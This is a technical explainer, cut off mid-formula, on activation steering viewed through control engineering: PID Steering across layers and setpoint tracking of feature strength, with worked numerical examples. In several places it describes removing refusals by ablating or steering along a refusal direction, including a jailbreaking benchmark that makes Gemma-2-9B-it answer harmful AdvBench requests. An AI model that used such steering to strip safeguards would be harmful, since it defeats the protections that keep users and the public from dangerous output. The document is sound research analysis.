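# Activation Steering as Feedback Control

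## Steering vectors and the basics of feedback control

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its internal numbers while it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more truthful, or more (or less) likely to refuse a request. Since about 2023, some have described it in terms of control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats, autopilots and cruise control. In this description, the model's internal state is the thing to be regulated, the numbers added to it are the input, and a rule called a controller computes how large the input should be.

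### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector works as a running sum to which every layer contributes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer the activation. Writing x for the activation of one token as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

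x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x (next layer) = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately, and Norm rescales the numbers first. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, selects a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Steering therefore requires choosing which layers and token positions to steer at. Some methods steer at a single layer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) steers at every layer, but only at the last token.

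### Computing a steering vector

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from only two prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the second from the first and multiplied the difference by a chosen number. Adding the result while the model continued "I hate you because" changed the continuation from disgust to adoration. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions that talked about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

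Two prompts differ in more ways than the one that interests the experimenter, so later work averages over many. The difference in means, now the usual source of steering vectors, takes a target set of examples that have the wanted property and a source set that lack it. For each layer k it subtracts one average activation from the other:

r(k) = μ_target(k) − μ_source(k)

To suppress refusals, for instance, the source set contains harmful requests and the target set contains harmless ones. The method does not need much data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples. On most of the 36 datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference vector, where 1 means the same direction.

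A stable vector may still steer poorly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours and found that a larger gap between positive and negative examples did not go with better steering (a correlation of −0.045), so the size of a vector can't be used to judge how strongly to apply it.

### Three operations on the activation

The simplest use of r is activation addition:

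x ← x + αr

The number α is the steering strength. Directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes a direction instead. With r rescaled to unit length, it is

x ← x − r rᵀx

Here rᵀx is the dot product of r and x, which measures how far the activation extends along r. Skifstad and colleagues call it the feature strength. Ablation subtracts that much of r, leaving a feature strength of zero.

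A two-dimensional example shows the difference between addition and ablation. If r = (1, 0) and two inputs have activations (3, 5) and (−1, 5), addition with α = 2 moves them to (5, 5) and (1, 5), which are as far apart as before. Ablation moves both to (0, 5).

Ablation has no adjustable strength, though. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this criticism and adds that the resulting activation is not guaranteed to lie anywhere meaningful. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation led to nonsense. Arditi and colleagues partly got around the lack of adjustment by adding the difference-in-means vector back after the ablation, which restored the refusals. The combined operation sets the component along r to one chosen value, regardless of its original value.

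Mean-AcT (mean activation transport) performs the same addition but estimates the vectors one layer at a time. Steering layer 1 changes the activations that layer 2 receives, so a vector estimated for the unsteered layer 2 no longer matches that layer's activations. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate the first layer's vector, run the examples again with that vector in place, estimate the second layer's vector from the altered activations, and continue this way through the last layer.

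Mean-shift vectors appear to reduce toxicity more when they are estimated one layer after another than all at once. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, used an automatic classifier to measure toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The unsteered model scored 4.17%. Vectors estimated all at once reduced this to 1.12%, and vectors estimated layer after layer reduced it to 0.68%. Each steered figure had a spread of about 0.2 points over ten runs. Llama3-8B showed the same ordering (5.80%, 1.78% and 1.21%), though with wider spreads.

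Rodríguez and colleagues also replace α with a number λ between 0 and 1 that interpolates between the original activation and the fully shifted one. They consider λ easier to interpret than an unbounded multiplier. For a pure mean shift, however, (1 − λ)x + λ(x + r) equals x + λr, so in Mean-AcT λ is the same multiplier as α, with a recommended range.

### One strength for every input

Finding α is mostly a matter of trial. Turner and colleagues tuned it together with the layer. The experimenters behind *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) searched by hand, on ten extra examples, for the smallest strength that had an effect and still left the text natural. A value found in this way may not travel. *Dr. No* (2026), a method that steers vision-language models to abstain from questions they cannot answer, worked best at a strength of 5 on one benchmark and 2 on another. (The two tests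 also used different layers and prompts, so the benchmark alone may not explain the gap.)

Steering has no effect if its strength is too low, while too much strength causes oversteering, in which the text becomes incoherent or other abilities suffer. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Expression of the wanted trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, except for a few formatting habits that benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, nearing zero at the highest strengths.

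Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the rise and fall with a simplified model of next-token prediction. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after contexts that have the property, minus its average after contexts that lack it. In their model, steering with strength α multiplies the original probability of z by exp(αM(z)), after which the probabilities of all tokens need rescaling so that they sum to 1. It follows that

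d log p(z) / dα = M(z) − (average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities)

The weighted average grows with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average, peaks when the average reaches its M, and then falls. Only the few tokens with the highest M never peak, and at large α they hold almost all the probability. This is one form of the collapse seen in experiments. The α at which a token peaks also depends on the probabilities before steering, which depend on the prompt, so the best α differs from prompt to prompt. The model assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept and that each context contains only one concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but they found the predicted patterns in tests on eleven language models.

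A constant steering vector shifts every input by the same amount, however strongly the input already expresses the feature. Suppose that source examples have an average feature strength of 0 and target examples an average of 4. The vector that moves the first average to the second adds 4 to every input, so an input at 3 ends at 7, while an input at −3 reaches only 1. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) objects that standard methods treat every input as though it came from the source set.

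Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. For each of 40 datasets, they varied the multiplier α from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose. The slope varied widely between inputs within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half the inputs moved in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from irrelevant cues, such as whether the target answer was labelled A or B. No positive α is right for the inputs that moved the wrong way, because the problem is the vector's direction. A rule that adjusts only the strength cannot fix this unless it can also reverse the sign.

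### Feedback control, with a heater

Control engineers face the fixed-α problem in almost every machine. When an electric heater warms a room, for example, the room is the plant, meaning the system under control. The setpoint is the temperature the occupant wants, say 20°C, and the error is the setpoint minus the current temperature. A disturbance is anything that changes the temperature and that the controller neither sets nor models, such as a cold spell or an open window.

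Suppose the room loses 0.1 kW for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. When it is 0°C outside, keeping the room at 20°C takes 2 kW. An open-loop controller sets the heater to 2 kW in advance and leaves it there. The room then settles at 10°C if the outside temperature falls to −10°C, and at 30°C if it rises to 10°C. A fixed α has the same weakness because it is tuned to suit the average example.

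A closed-loop controller measures the temperature while the system runs and makes the power depend on it. The simplest version is proportional: power equals the error times a constant, the gain K_p. Let the gain be 0.4 kW per degree. The temperature T settles where the heating balances the loss, which on the 0°C day means

0.4 × (20 − T) = 0.1 × T, so T = 16°C

When it is −10°C outside, the same calculation gives a room temperature of 14°C. A ten-degree change in the weather now changes the room temperature by two degrees, compared with ten under open-loop heating.

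But the room never reaches 20°C. Staying at 20°C takes 2 kW, and a proportional controller supplies no power at zero error, so the temperature settles where the error is just large enough to produce the heat that balances the loss. Engineers call this the steady-state error. On the 0°C day it equals 2 / (K_p + 0.1), so a gain of 1.9 cuts it from four degrees to one, but no finite gain removes it. Raising the gain also makes plants that respond with a delay start to oscillate.

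The standard remedy is the PID controller, whose name stands for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Nicolas Minorsky published the theory in 1922, after studying how a helmsman steers a ship:

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + K_d de/dt

Here u is the input to the plant, e is the error, and the three gains are zero or positive. The first term is the proportional correction. The second term grows while the error is positive. If the temperature settles under a constant disturbance, the accumulated sum must have stopped changing, which can happen only when the error is zero. From then on, the second term supplies the whole 2 kW.

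The integral's accumulated error also causes overshoot, which means passing the setpoint before settling. Suppose the room starts at 10°C on the 0°C day and takes 0.7 kWh to warm by one degree, with K_p still at 0.4 and K_i at 0.5 kW per degree-hour. The room reaches 20°C after about 1.9 hours. By then the integral has accumulated 9.4 degree-hours and the heater is running at 4.7 kW, although 2 kW would hold the room at 20°C. The integral shrinks only while the error is negative, when the room is too warm, so the temperature peaks near 22.7°C before it comes back down.

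The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes. As the room warms, the error shrinks, de/dt is negative, and the term reduces heater power before the room reaches the target temperature. This damps oscillations in a plant with momentum or lag. In trials of Minorsky's design on the battleship USS New Mexico, proportional and integral terms alone left the heading swinging by 2° to either side, and adding the derivative term cut the swing to a sixth of a degree.

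Whether a derivative term damps an overshoot depends on the plant. The heater's room has no lag of this kind, and a derivative gain of 0.7 kWh per degree makes its overshoot worse. The warm-up takes longer, so the integral accumulates for longer and the peak rises to about 24°C.

### Carrying the vocabulary over to a transformer

To apply feedback control to a language model, most authors treat each layer as a time step, though others count one step per generated token. In the layer-based version, the plant is the stack of layers, the state is the activation, and the input is the vector that steering adds at each layer. The setpoint may be the average activation of the target examples or a chosen feature strength. Disturbances include differences between a given prompt and the average prompt.

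Nguyen and colleagues treat the difference in means as the error and α as the proportional gain. They argue that activation addition, directional ablation and Mean-AcT are all proportional controllers and so suffer from steady-state error, and they therefore propose adding integral and derivative terms across layers. Skifstad and colleagues object that the resulting controller is in effect open loop, because its signals are computed in advance. They use "closed loop" only for an intervention that depends on the current prompt's activation.

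The objection is right about activation addition under the definition used for the heater. Once r and α are set, the method adds the same αr for every prompt, regardless of any measurement on that prompt. Mean-AcT does account for its own earlier corrections, but it measures them in advance on the training examples. Ablation does use feedback, because it computes its input, −r rᵀx, from the live activation x. This input is a proportional correction with a setpoint of zero and a fixed gain of 1, so ablation, the oldest method in this group with real feedback, has no strength setting.

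Treating a heater as a closed loop is useful because an engineer can then use the heat loss and the gain to calculate in advance that the room will settle four degrees below the target. A transformer is harder to analyze this way. Its layers are nonlinear, a pass through them lasts only a few dozen steps, and users care about the text, which the activation determines only indirectly. Under those conditions, does describing steering in terms of setpoints, gains and steady-state errors provide guarantees about strength and overshoot, or does it only rename rules that people already used?

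## PID steering: proportional, integral and derivative terms across layers

PID Steering builds a controller out of ordinary steering vectors. Nguyen and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026 as a remedy for the steady-state error they attribute to existing methods.

### Existing methods as proportional controllers

A controller acts on an error, which is the difference between a setpoint and a current value. Nguyen and colleagues take the current value to be the activation of a source example, such as a harmful request that the model refuses. The setpoint is the activation of a target example at the same layer, so it changes from layer to layer. Since a new prompt has no matching target example, they average over the source and target sets. The average error at layer k is the difference in means, r(k), and a proportional controller with gain K_p supplies the input u(k) = K_p r(k).

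Next they write the steered model as a system that changes continuously in time:

dx/dt = f(steer(x, u), t) − x

Here f is the computation of a layer, and "steer" is whatever rule combines the activation with the steering vector. Replacing the time derivative with the difference between consecutive layers gives

x(k) − x(k−1) = f(steer(x(k−1), u(k−1))) − x(k−1)

The term x(k−1) cancels, which leaves an instruction to steer the activation and then run the layer. Any steered transformer does this. On this account the three older methods differ only in how they estimate r and in which steering rule they use:

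| Method | Estimation of r(k) | Steering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | all layers at once | x + u |
| Directional ablation | all layers at once | x − u uᵀx |
| Mean-AcT | one layer after another | x + u |

The differential equation adds little to the argument because its last term is included so that it cancels. The claim depends on interpreting r as an error and the steering strength α as a gain. This interpretation fits the two methods that add a vector, at least on average over the training examples.

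The description of steering as proportional control fits ablation less well. With u = K_p r, the ablation rule removes K_p² r rᵀx, so doubling the gain quadruples the correction, whereas a proportional controller would double it. Ablation also rescales r to unit length, which discards the size of the average error. Its correction is proportional to each prompt's own feature strength rather than to the average error r.

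### Why a proportional controller would leave an error

The steady-state error depends on how an error at one layer affects the next. Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear function near the target activations and average over pairs of source and target examples, which gives

r(k+1) = A(k) (r(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

The matrix A(k) is the layer's average Jacobian, which maps small changes in the layer's input to changes in its output. The vector w(k) is the disturbance.

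Two pairs of examples show where the disturbance w comes from. Suppose the activation is a single number, the errors are 2 and 0, and the layer multiplies differences by 1.1 in the first pair and by 0.7 in the second. Without steering, the errors become 2.2 and 0, which average 1.1. Multiplying the average error of 1 by the average multiplier of 0.9 gives only 0.9. The remaining 0.2 is w, and it arises because the pair with the larger error also has the larger multiplier. Nguyen and colleagues also include in w whatever the linear approximation leaves out.

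If w settles at a nonzero value, a proportional controller can't bring the error to zero, for the same reason as in the heater example.

### The PID law

PID Steering replaces K_p r(k) with

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The proportional term is the old steering vector. The integral term adds up the errors at all earlier layers. The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. Each term's gain is a single nonnegative number that applies to every layer and every coordinate of the activation.

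Summing vectors from different layers is useful only if they point in similar directions. Nguyen and colleagues rely here on earlier work by Vu and Nguyen, who found that without steering, the error vectors of any two layers have a positive cosine similarity. This is fairly weak support, since two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.1 are nearly perpendicular.

### Computing the vectors layer by layer

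The law has two forms, which differ in how the experimenter obtains r(k).

In the non-sequential form, the experimenter computes the difference in means at every layer from one run of the examples through the unsteered model, and the law turns these r(k) into all the u(k) by arithmetic. With K_p = 1, K_i = 0.05 and K_d = 0.01, for example,

u(k) = 1.01 r(k) + 0.04 r(k−1) + 0.05 (r(k−2) + … + r(0))

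In the non-sequential form, the r(k) come from the unsteered model, so a correction at layer 3 doesn't change the error that the control law uses at layer 4, and steering doesn't keep the accumulated sum from growing. After 20 layers, the integral term equals 0.05 times the sum of 20 vectors, which is their average. If the vectors were all alike, adding this term would double the strength of the intervention. The non-sequential form is therefore hard to tell apart from a plain steering vector whose strength rises with depth, and a fair test would compare the two.

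The sequential form takes over the estimation procedure of Mean-AcT:

1. Run the target examples through the unsteered model and record their average activation at every layer.
2. At the first steered layer, average the activations of the source examples and subtract this from the target average to get r(0). There are no earlier errors, so u(0) = K_p r(0).
3. Add u(0) to the activation of every source example and run the next layer on the results.
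4. Average the new source activations and compute r(1). Add r(0) to the running sum, take the difference r(1) − r(0), and combine the three terms into u(1).
5. Add u(1) to the source activations, run the next layer, and go on in this way to the last layer.

While the procedure runs, the experimenter must store the current activations of all source examples, the target averages, the running sum and the previous error. Afterwards only the vectors u(k) remain, one per layer. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, these vectors contain about 60,000 numbers in total. The sequential form adds two gains, K_i and K_d, to Mean-AcT and reduces to it when both are zero.

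The sequential form contains a feedback loop, since each r(k) reflects the corrections at earlier layers. But the loop runs only on the training examples, so Skifstad and colleagues object that the method is in effect open loop. The control law also works with other steering rules. For ablation, the stored u(k) replaces r in the projection.

### A scalar example

The effect of each term is easier to see when the error is a single number. Let A = 0.9 and w = 0.2 at every layer, as in the first step of the two-pair example, and let the error start at 1:

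e(k+1) = 0.9 (e(k) − u(k)) + 0.2, with e(0) = 1

With proportional control alone and K_p = 0.5, the error follows e(k+1) = 0.45 e(k) + 0.2. It falls to 0.65, then 0.49, and settles at 0.2 / 0.55, or about 0.36.

Now add an integral term with K_i = 0.3. At layer 0 the sum is empty, so the error at layer 1 is again 0.65. The sum is now 1, and the input is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.625. This gives

e(2) = 0.9 × (0.65 − 0.625) + 0.2 = 0.22

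At layer 2 the sum has grown to 1.65, and the input is 0.61, nearly three times the remaining error. The result is

e(3) = 0.9 × (0.22 − 0.61) + 0.2 = −0.15

The error has passed through zero, but the accumulated sum is still far above its steady-state value, so the error keeps falling until layer 5.

For the third controller, add a derivative term with K_d = 0.2, which is zero at the first layer because there is no earlier error to compare with:

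| Layer | P | PI | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.39 | −0.37 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.38 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| 6 | 0.37 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The integral term removes the steady-state error, but slowly. Under PI control the error rises back above zero, reaches 0.17 at layer 11, and stays within 0.03 of zero only from layer 19 on, most of the way through Gemma-2-2B. At layer 5 the PI controller is further from its target than the proportional controller alone. If steering starts with few layers left, the model might run out of layers before the integral term helps. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that depth is finite and that they don't know at which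 layer the error will settle, so they want it to fall fast without a large overshoot.

The derivative term reduces the overshoot by less than a tenth, from −0.43 to −0.39. As with the heater, it weakens the correction while the error is falling, which leaves more error for the integral term to accumulate. By layer 3, the accumulated error is 1.94 with the derivative term and 1.87 without it. A larger derivative gain has the same problem. At K_d = 0.4, the error still falls to about −0.40, one layer later.

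Raising the proportional gain works much better here. With K_p = 1, K_i = 0.3 and no derivative term, the lowest error is −0.12. Most of the initial error is gone after one layer, so the integral term has little to accumulate.

### Before or after the correction

The table lists the steady-state error before the controller adds its input. With K_p = 1 and no other term, the input cancels the whole error, so the average source activation is exactly on target immediately after each addition. The next layer's disturbance then creates an error of 0.2, which the next input cancels.

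Under PI control, by contrast, the error before the addition is zero once the controller has settled, but the integral term still supplies an input of about 0.22. This input pushes the average activation past the target by the same amount. The next layer shrinks the excess to 0.2, and the disturbance cancels it.

A proportional controller with a gain of 1 puts the average activation on target as it enters each layer, while a settled PI controller puts it on target as it leaves. The second is preferable at the end of the network, because the model converts the last layer's output into token probabilities and no later layer can correct it. In the middle of the network, it's less clear which is better. Rodríguez and colleagues recommend strengths up to 1 for Mean-AcT, and a strength of 1 is equivalent to a proportional gain of 1, so the older method can already put the average on target at each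 layer where it steers.

An integral term can also help when small corrections have no effect. *Closing the Loop* uses a PID controller to steer a symbolic music model through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a long list of features and keeps only the largest few. If the steering strength is too small, the chosen feature stays below the cut-off and the intervention has no effect. The integral term accumulates error until the strength is large enough to lift the feature above the cut-off. This controller acts across generation steps rather than layers, but the benefit comes from accumulating error and doesn't depend on that choice.

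### Choosing the gains

Nguyen and colleagues choose the gains one at a time, starting with K_p. They find that the bound on the error shrinks fastest at K_p = 1, where the input cancels the whole average error. They then derive an interval of K_i in which they expect the system to remain stable. At K_p = 1, this interval is |K_i| < 1/M, where M is the largest factor by which any layer's average Jacobian can stretch a vector.

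The interval is −0.23 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, and −0.1355 to 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B. These limits imply that M is about 4.3 and 7.4, respectively. The intervals include negative values only because the condition limits the gain's size, not its sign. A negative K_i would push in the direction of the accumulated error, and in the scalar example with K_p = 1 it makes the error grow without limit.

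Convergence should be fastest when K_i is about a quarter of its upper limit, and Nguyen and colleagues put that K_i at 0.056 for Gemma-2-9B-it. This setting also causes a large overshoot, so they add a small K_d to damp it. They say they have no theorem showing that this combination is best, but they find it natural to expect that fast PI gains with a suitable derivative term can outperform more cautious values of K_i.

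They checked these expectations by sweeping all three gains on two tasks. The first was jailbreaking, in which steering should make Gemma-2-9B-it comply with harmful requests. They scored the answers with Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe text, and with a large model as judge. The second was reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, again scored with a classifier and a model as judge.

On the jailbreaking task, raising K_i had a substantial effect, with the largest gains between 0.05 and 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect as a reduction in harmfulness, which looks like a mistake, since the task is to produce harmful answers and they count a higher Llama Guard score as better elsewhere. On the toxicity task, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. Both useful ranges lie inside the calculated intervals, and the jailbreaking range contains the predicted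 value of 0.056.

Large values of the integral gain K_i worsened results when the proportional gain K_p was small. On the jailbreaking task, scores were poor in some regions of high K_i. Setting the derivative gain K_d between 0.01 and 0.05 removed these regions, and scores again improved smoothly as K_i increased. K_d also helped at high K_i on the toxicity task, particularly at K_p = 0. Changing K_p altered the size of these effects but not the overall pattern.

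The scalar example shows why a small K_p makes a large K_i risky. For gains between 0 and 1, the PI controller in the example is stable only if

0.9 × (1 − K_p + K_i) < 1, or K_i < K_p + 0.11

The gain K_i = 0.3 is well within this limit at K_p = 0.5 but outside it at K_p = 0, where the error oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 8% per layer. With no proportional term to reduce the error promptly, the correction depends entirely on the integral term, which acts too late.

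The sweeps are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. The scores are based on the model's text, and a poor score at high K_i could come from oscillating activations or from oversteering, since the integral term also makes the intervention stronger. Separating the two would require recording the error at each layer, at the same settings that produced the poor scores.

The evidence for the derivative term is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues report that raising K_d from 0 to 0.01 on Gemma-2-9B-it increased the Llama Guard score from 76.61 to 78.53, which they attribute to damping. They give no measure of spread for this improvement. Their jailbreaking tests use a held-out fifth of AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful requests. If the K_d comparison used the same set, the improvement is about two requests out of 104.

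A gain of 0.01 is also very small. In the scalar example, even K_d = 0.05 moves the lowest error only from −0.43 to −0.42. The comparison is rough because layers in Gemma-2-9B-it can multiply some differences by much more than 0.9, which strengthens the effect of every gain. Still, a difference of two requests could easily have another cause.

The two sweeps cover two tasks and two model sizes, and their results agree. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains behave alike across architectures, but both models belong to the Gemma 2 family, so the sweeps provide little evidence about other architectures.

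Nguyen and colleagues choose the gains in sequence, a strategy they call "stability-first, one-gain-at-a-time". This makes the role of each term clear, but they acknowledge that it may miss the best combination of gains and overlook other stable ones. The acceptable values of one gain can depend on another, as in the limit K_i < K_p + 0.11. For future work, they suggest numerical methods based on linear matrix inequalities, which can search for all the gains together.

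PID Steering currently requires the user to set three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d, while activation addition requires only one coefficient. The analysis gives a starting value for K_p, and one for K_i once the user has estimated M from the model's Jacobians. It also gives upper bounds on K_d, but these depend on quantities the user would also have to estimate, so a sweep seems the more likely way to choose K_d in practice.

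## Tracking a target value measured on the live activation

PID Steering applies the same vectors to every prompt, whatever the three gains are, because the experimenter computes the vectors before the model reads the prompt. Other methods fix only a target value in advance. During the run, they measure the activation the current prompt produces and use it to compute the correction.

### Where each method measures the error

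An example with two prompts shows what this changes. Suppose the target feature strength is 4 at two successive layers. At the first layer, the strength starts at 3 for prompt A and −3 for prompt B. The layer then multiplies the strength by 0.9, and other features add 0.6 to A's strength and subtract 0.4 from B's. To keep the arithmetic short, A and B are also the training examples, and every controller is proportional with a gain of 1.

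In the non-sequential form of PID Steering, the experimenter runs the unsteered model and finds average strengths of 0 and 0.1 at the two layers, so the vectors add 4 and then 3.9. The first addition already brings the average close to the target, but the second vector doesn't account for this because it was computed from the unsteered model.

In the sequential form, the experimenter applies the first vector before measuring the second error. The average at the second layer is now 3.7, so the second vector adds only 0.3.

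A live controller measures A and B separately. At the first layer it adds 1 to A and 7 to B. A then arrives at the second layer at 4.2 and B at 3.2, so the next corrections are −0.2 and 0.8. The table gives the strengths just after each correction:

| Error measured on | A, first layer | B, first layer | A, second layer | B, second layer | Average, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered averages | 7 | 1 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
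| Steered averages | 7 | 1 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Each live activation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Because of the difference between the last two rows, Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering is in effect open loop, since its input doesn't depend on the current prompt's activation. If something in a new prompt lowers the feature's strength at layer 10, PID Steering still applies the same vector at layer 11.

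Feedback based on the average is still useful. In the table, the second vector adds 0.3 rather than 3.9 because the experimenter measured the effect of the first one. This benefit remains after the vectors are frozen, provided that new prompts respond to steering roughly as the training examples did.

The toxicity tests by Nguyen and colleagues give the reply some support. Estimating the vectors in sequence helped Mean-AcT on both models but made little difference to Linear-AcT, a variant by Rodríguez and colleagues that also rescales each number in the activation. With Linear-AcT, toxicity rose from 0.95% to 1.00% on Gemma2-2B and fell from 1.87% to 1.68% on Llama3-8B. Both changes are smaller than the spread between runs.

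The frozen loop controls only the average, though. A and B start 6 apart, and after two sequential corrections they are 6.4 apart, since adding the same number to both can't bring them closer together. The linear model of the error shows that this holds for any choice of gains. Let e(k) be the error of one prompt and r(k) the average error, and suppose that the layer has the same Jacobian A(k) for all prompts. Then e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) and r(k+1) = A(k)(r(k) − u(k)). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

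e(k+1) − r(k+1) = A(k) (e(k) − r(k))

The input u(k) cancels, so a shared correction does not affect how far a prompt lies from the average, whether the correction comes from a P, PI or PID law.

When the Jacobians differ between prompts, this leftover spread also disturbs the average. In the earlier example with two pairs, the errors were 2 and 0, and the layer multiplied them by 1.1 and 0.7. A shared correction of 1 leaves errors of 1 and −1, which the layer turns into 1.1 and −0.7. Their average, 0.2, is the disturbance that an integral term is supposed to counteract. Separate corrections of 2 and 0 would leave no error for the layer to multiply, so the disturbance would be zero. At least in this example, the steady-state error exists only because both prompts receive the same correction.

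Correcting each prompt separately requires a separate error for each one. A new prompt has no matching target example, so its full error vector is unknown. A controller can instead regulate a single number.

### A setpoint for feature strength

Skifstad and colleagues regulate the feature strength. Write z(k) for the live activation at layer k, and μ(k), without a subscript, for the length of that layer's difference-in-means vector r(k). Dividing r(k) by its length gives the unit direction v(k). The feature strength and its target are

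β(k) = v(k)ᵀ z(k)

β*(k) = λ μ(k)

The user chooses λ once for the whole model. The factor μ(k) scales the target to each layer, because activations are much larger at some layers than at others and a single β* would push strongly at one layer and weakly at another. If μ is 4 at an early layer and 20 at a late one, λ = 1.5 sets the targets to 6 and 30.

Leaving out the layer index, the correction that reaches the target is

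z ← z + (β* − vᵀz) v

We can check this by taking the dot product of both sides with v. Since vᵀv = 1, the new strength is vᵀz + β* − vᵀz, which equals β*.

Many other changes would also reach the target, but this is the smallest. To prove it, let d be any change that does so, and split it into a part along v and a part p perpendicular to v:

d = c v + p, with vᵀp = 0

Reaching the target requires vᵀ(z + d) = β*. Because vᵀp = 0, this reduces to c = β* − vᵀz, so every change that reaches the target has the same component along v. By Pythagoras, the squared length of d is c² + ‖p‖². Since c is fixed, this length is smallest only when p = 0, which gives the correction above.

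For instance, let v = (1, 0), z = (−3, 5) and β* = 4. The correction is (7, 0), which has length 7. The change (7, 2) also reaches the target, but its length is about 7.3 and it alters the second coordinate unnecessarily.

The result is exact, but it covers only the length of a single change at one layer. A short change may have a large effect on the text if later layers amplify it, and making each correction as small as possible may not minimize their total size. Skifstad and colleagues address the second problem by multiplying the correction by LQR gains, which account for how later layers will transform it.

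Activation addition pushes every prompt's activation in the same direction, whereas the setpoint correction pulls the activation back if it is above the target. Suppose v points from toxic towards harmless text and the target is 4. The correction then lowers a prompt at 6 by 2, so the model represents it as less harmless. To set a minimum level of harmlessness, one would apply the correction only when β* − β is positive.

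#### Zero is an arbitrary starting point

A weakness of the formula β* = λμ is that it measures the target from zero, while μ is only the distance between the average strengths of the source and target examples and doesn't depend on where those averages lie. If the source examples average 0 and the target examples average 4, λ = 1 moves a prompt to the target average. But if the averages are 10 and 14, μ is still 4, so λ = 1 still sets the target to 4. A typical source prompt would then drop from 10 to 4, which is further from the target examples than where it started.

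Adding the source average to the setpoint would fix this:

β* = vᵀμ_source + λμ

In this version, λ = 0 always means the source average and λ = 1 the target average. In Skifstad and colleagues' formula, the meaning of λ depends on each layer's offset, so the user has to find a good value by trial and error, much as with α.

#### Several features at once

A controller can track two features by measuring an error for each and adding a correction for each. Skifstad and colleagues do this with features for football and churches. They assume that feature directions are nearly perpendicular and found this assumption good enough for steering.

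If the directions overlap, each correction also changes the other feature. For example, if v₁ᵀv₂ = 0.5 and both features are 2 below target, adding 2v₁ + 2v₂ raises each by 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, an overshoot of 1. The smallest change that reaches both targets is (4/3)v₁ + (4/3)v₂, because 4/3 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 2. Finding these coefficients requires solving a linear system with one equation per feature, which takes little compute for a handful of features.

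### Older methods that already used feedback

Setting β* = 0 turns the setpoint correction into −v vᵀz, which is directional ablation. Directional ablation has therefore always been closed loop, unlike activation addition.

The comparison also shows how to give ablation the strength setting it lacks. With a gain g in front of the correction, the new feature strength is

β_new = (1 − g) β + g β*

A gain of g = 0 leaves the strength unchanged, g = 0.5 closes half the distance to the target for every prompt, and g = 1 brings the strength to the target. Any gain between 0 and 2 brings the strength closer to the target, although gains above 1 overshoot it.

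A nonzero setpoint isn't new either. When Arditi and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector back after ablation, they computed z − v vᵀz + r. Since r = μv, this equals

z + (μ − vᵀz) v

which is the setpoint correction with λ = 1. Their combined operation from 2024 thus contains the whole rule for a single layer. Skifstad and colleagues contributed the adjustable multiple λ, the use of the error at every layer, and the connection to controllers that do more with the error than cancel it.

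Linear-AcT has a feedback term as well. It replaces each number x in the activation with ωx + b, where ω and b come from the training examples. For ω below 1, the change it makes can be rearranged as

(ω − 1) x + b = (1 − ω) (b / (1 − ω) − x)

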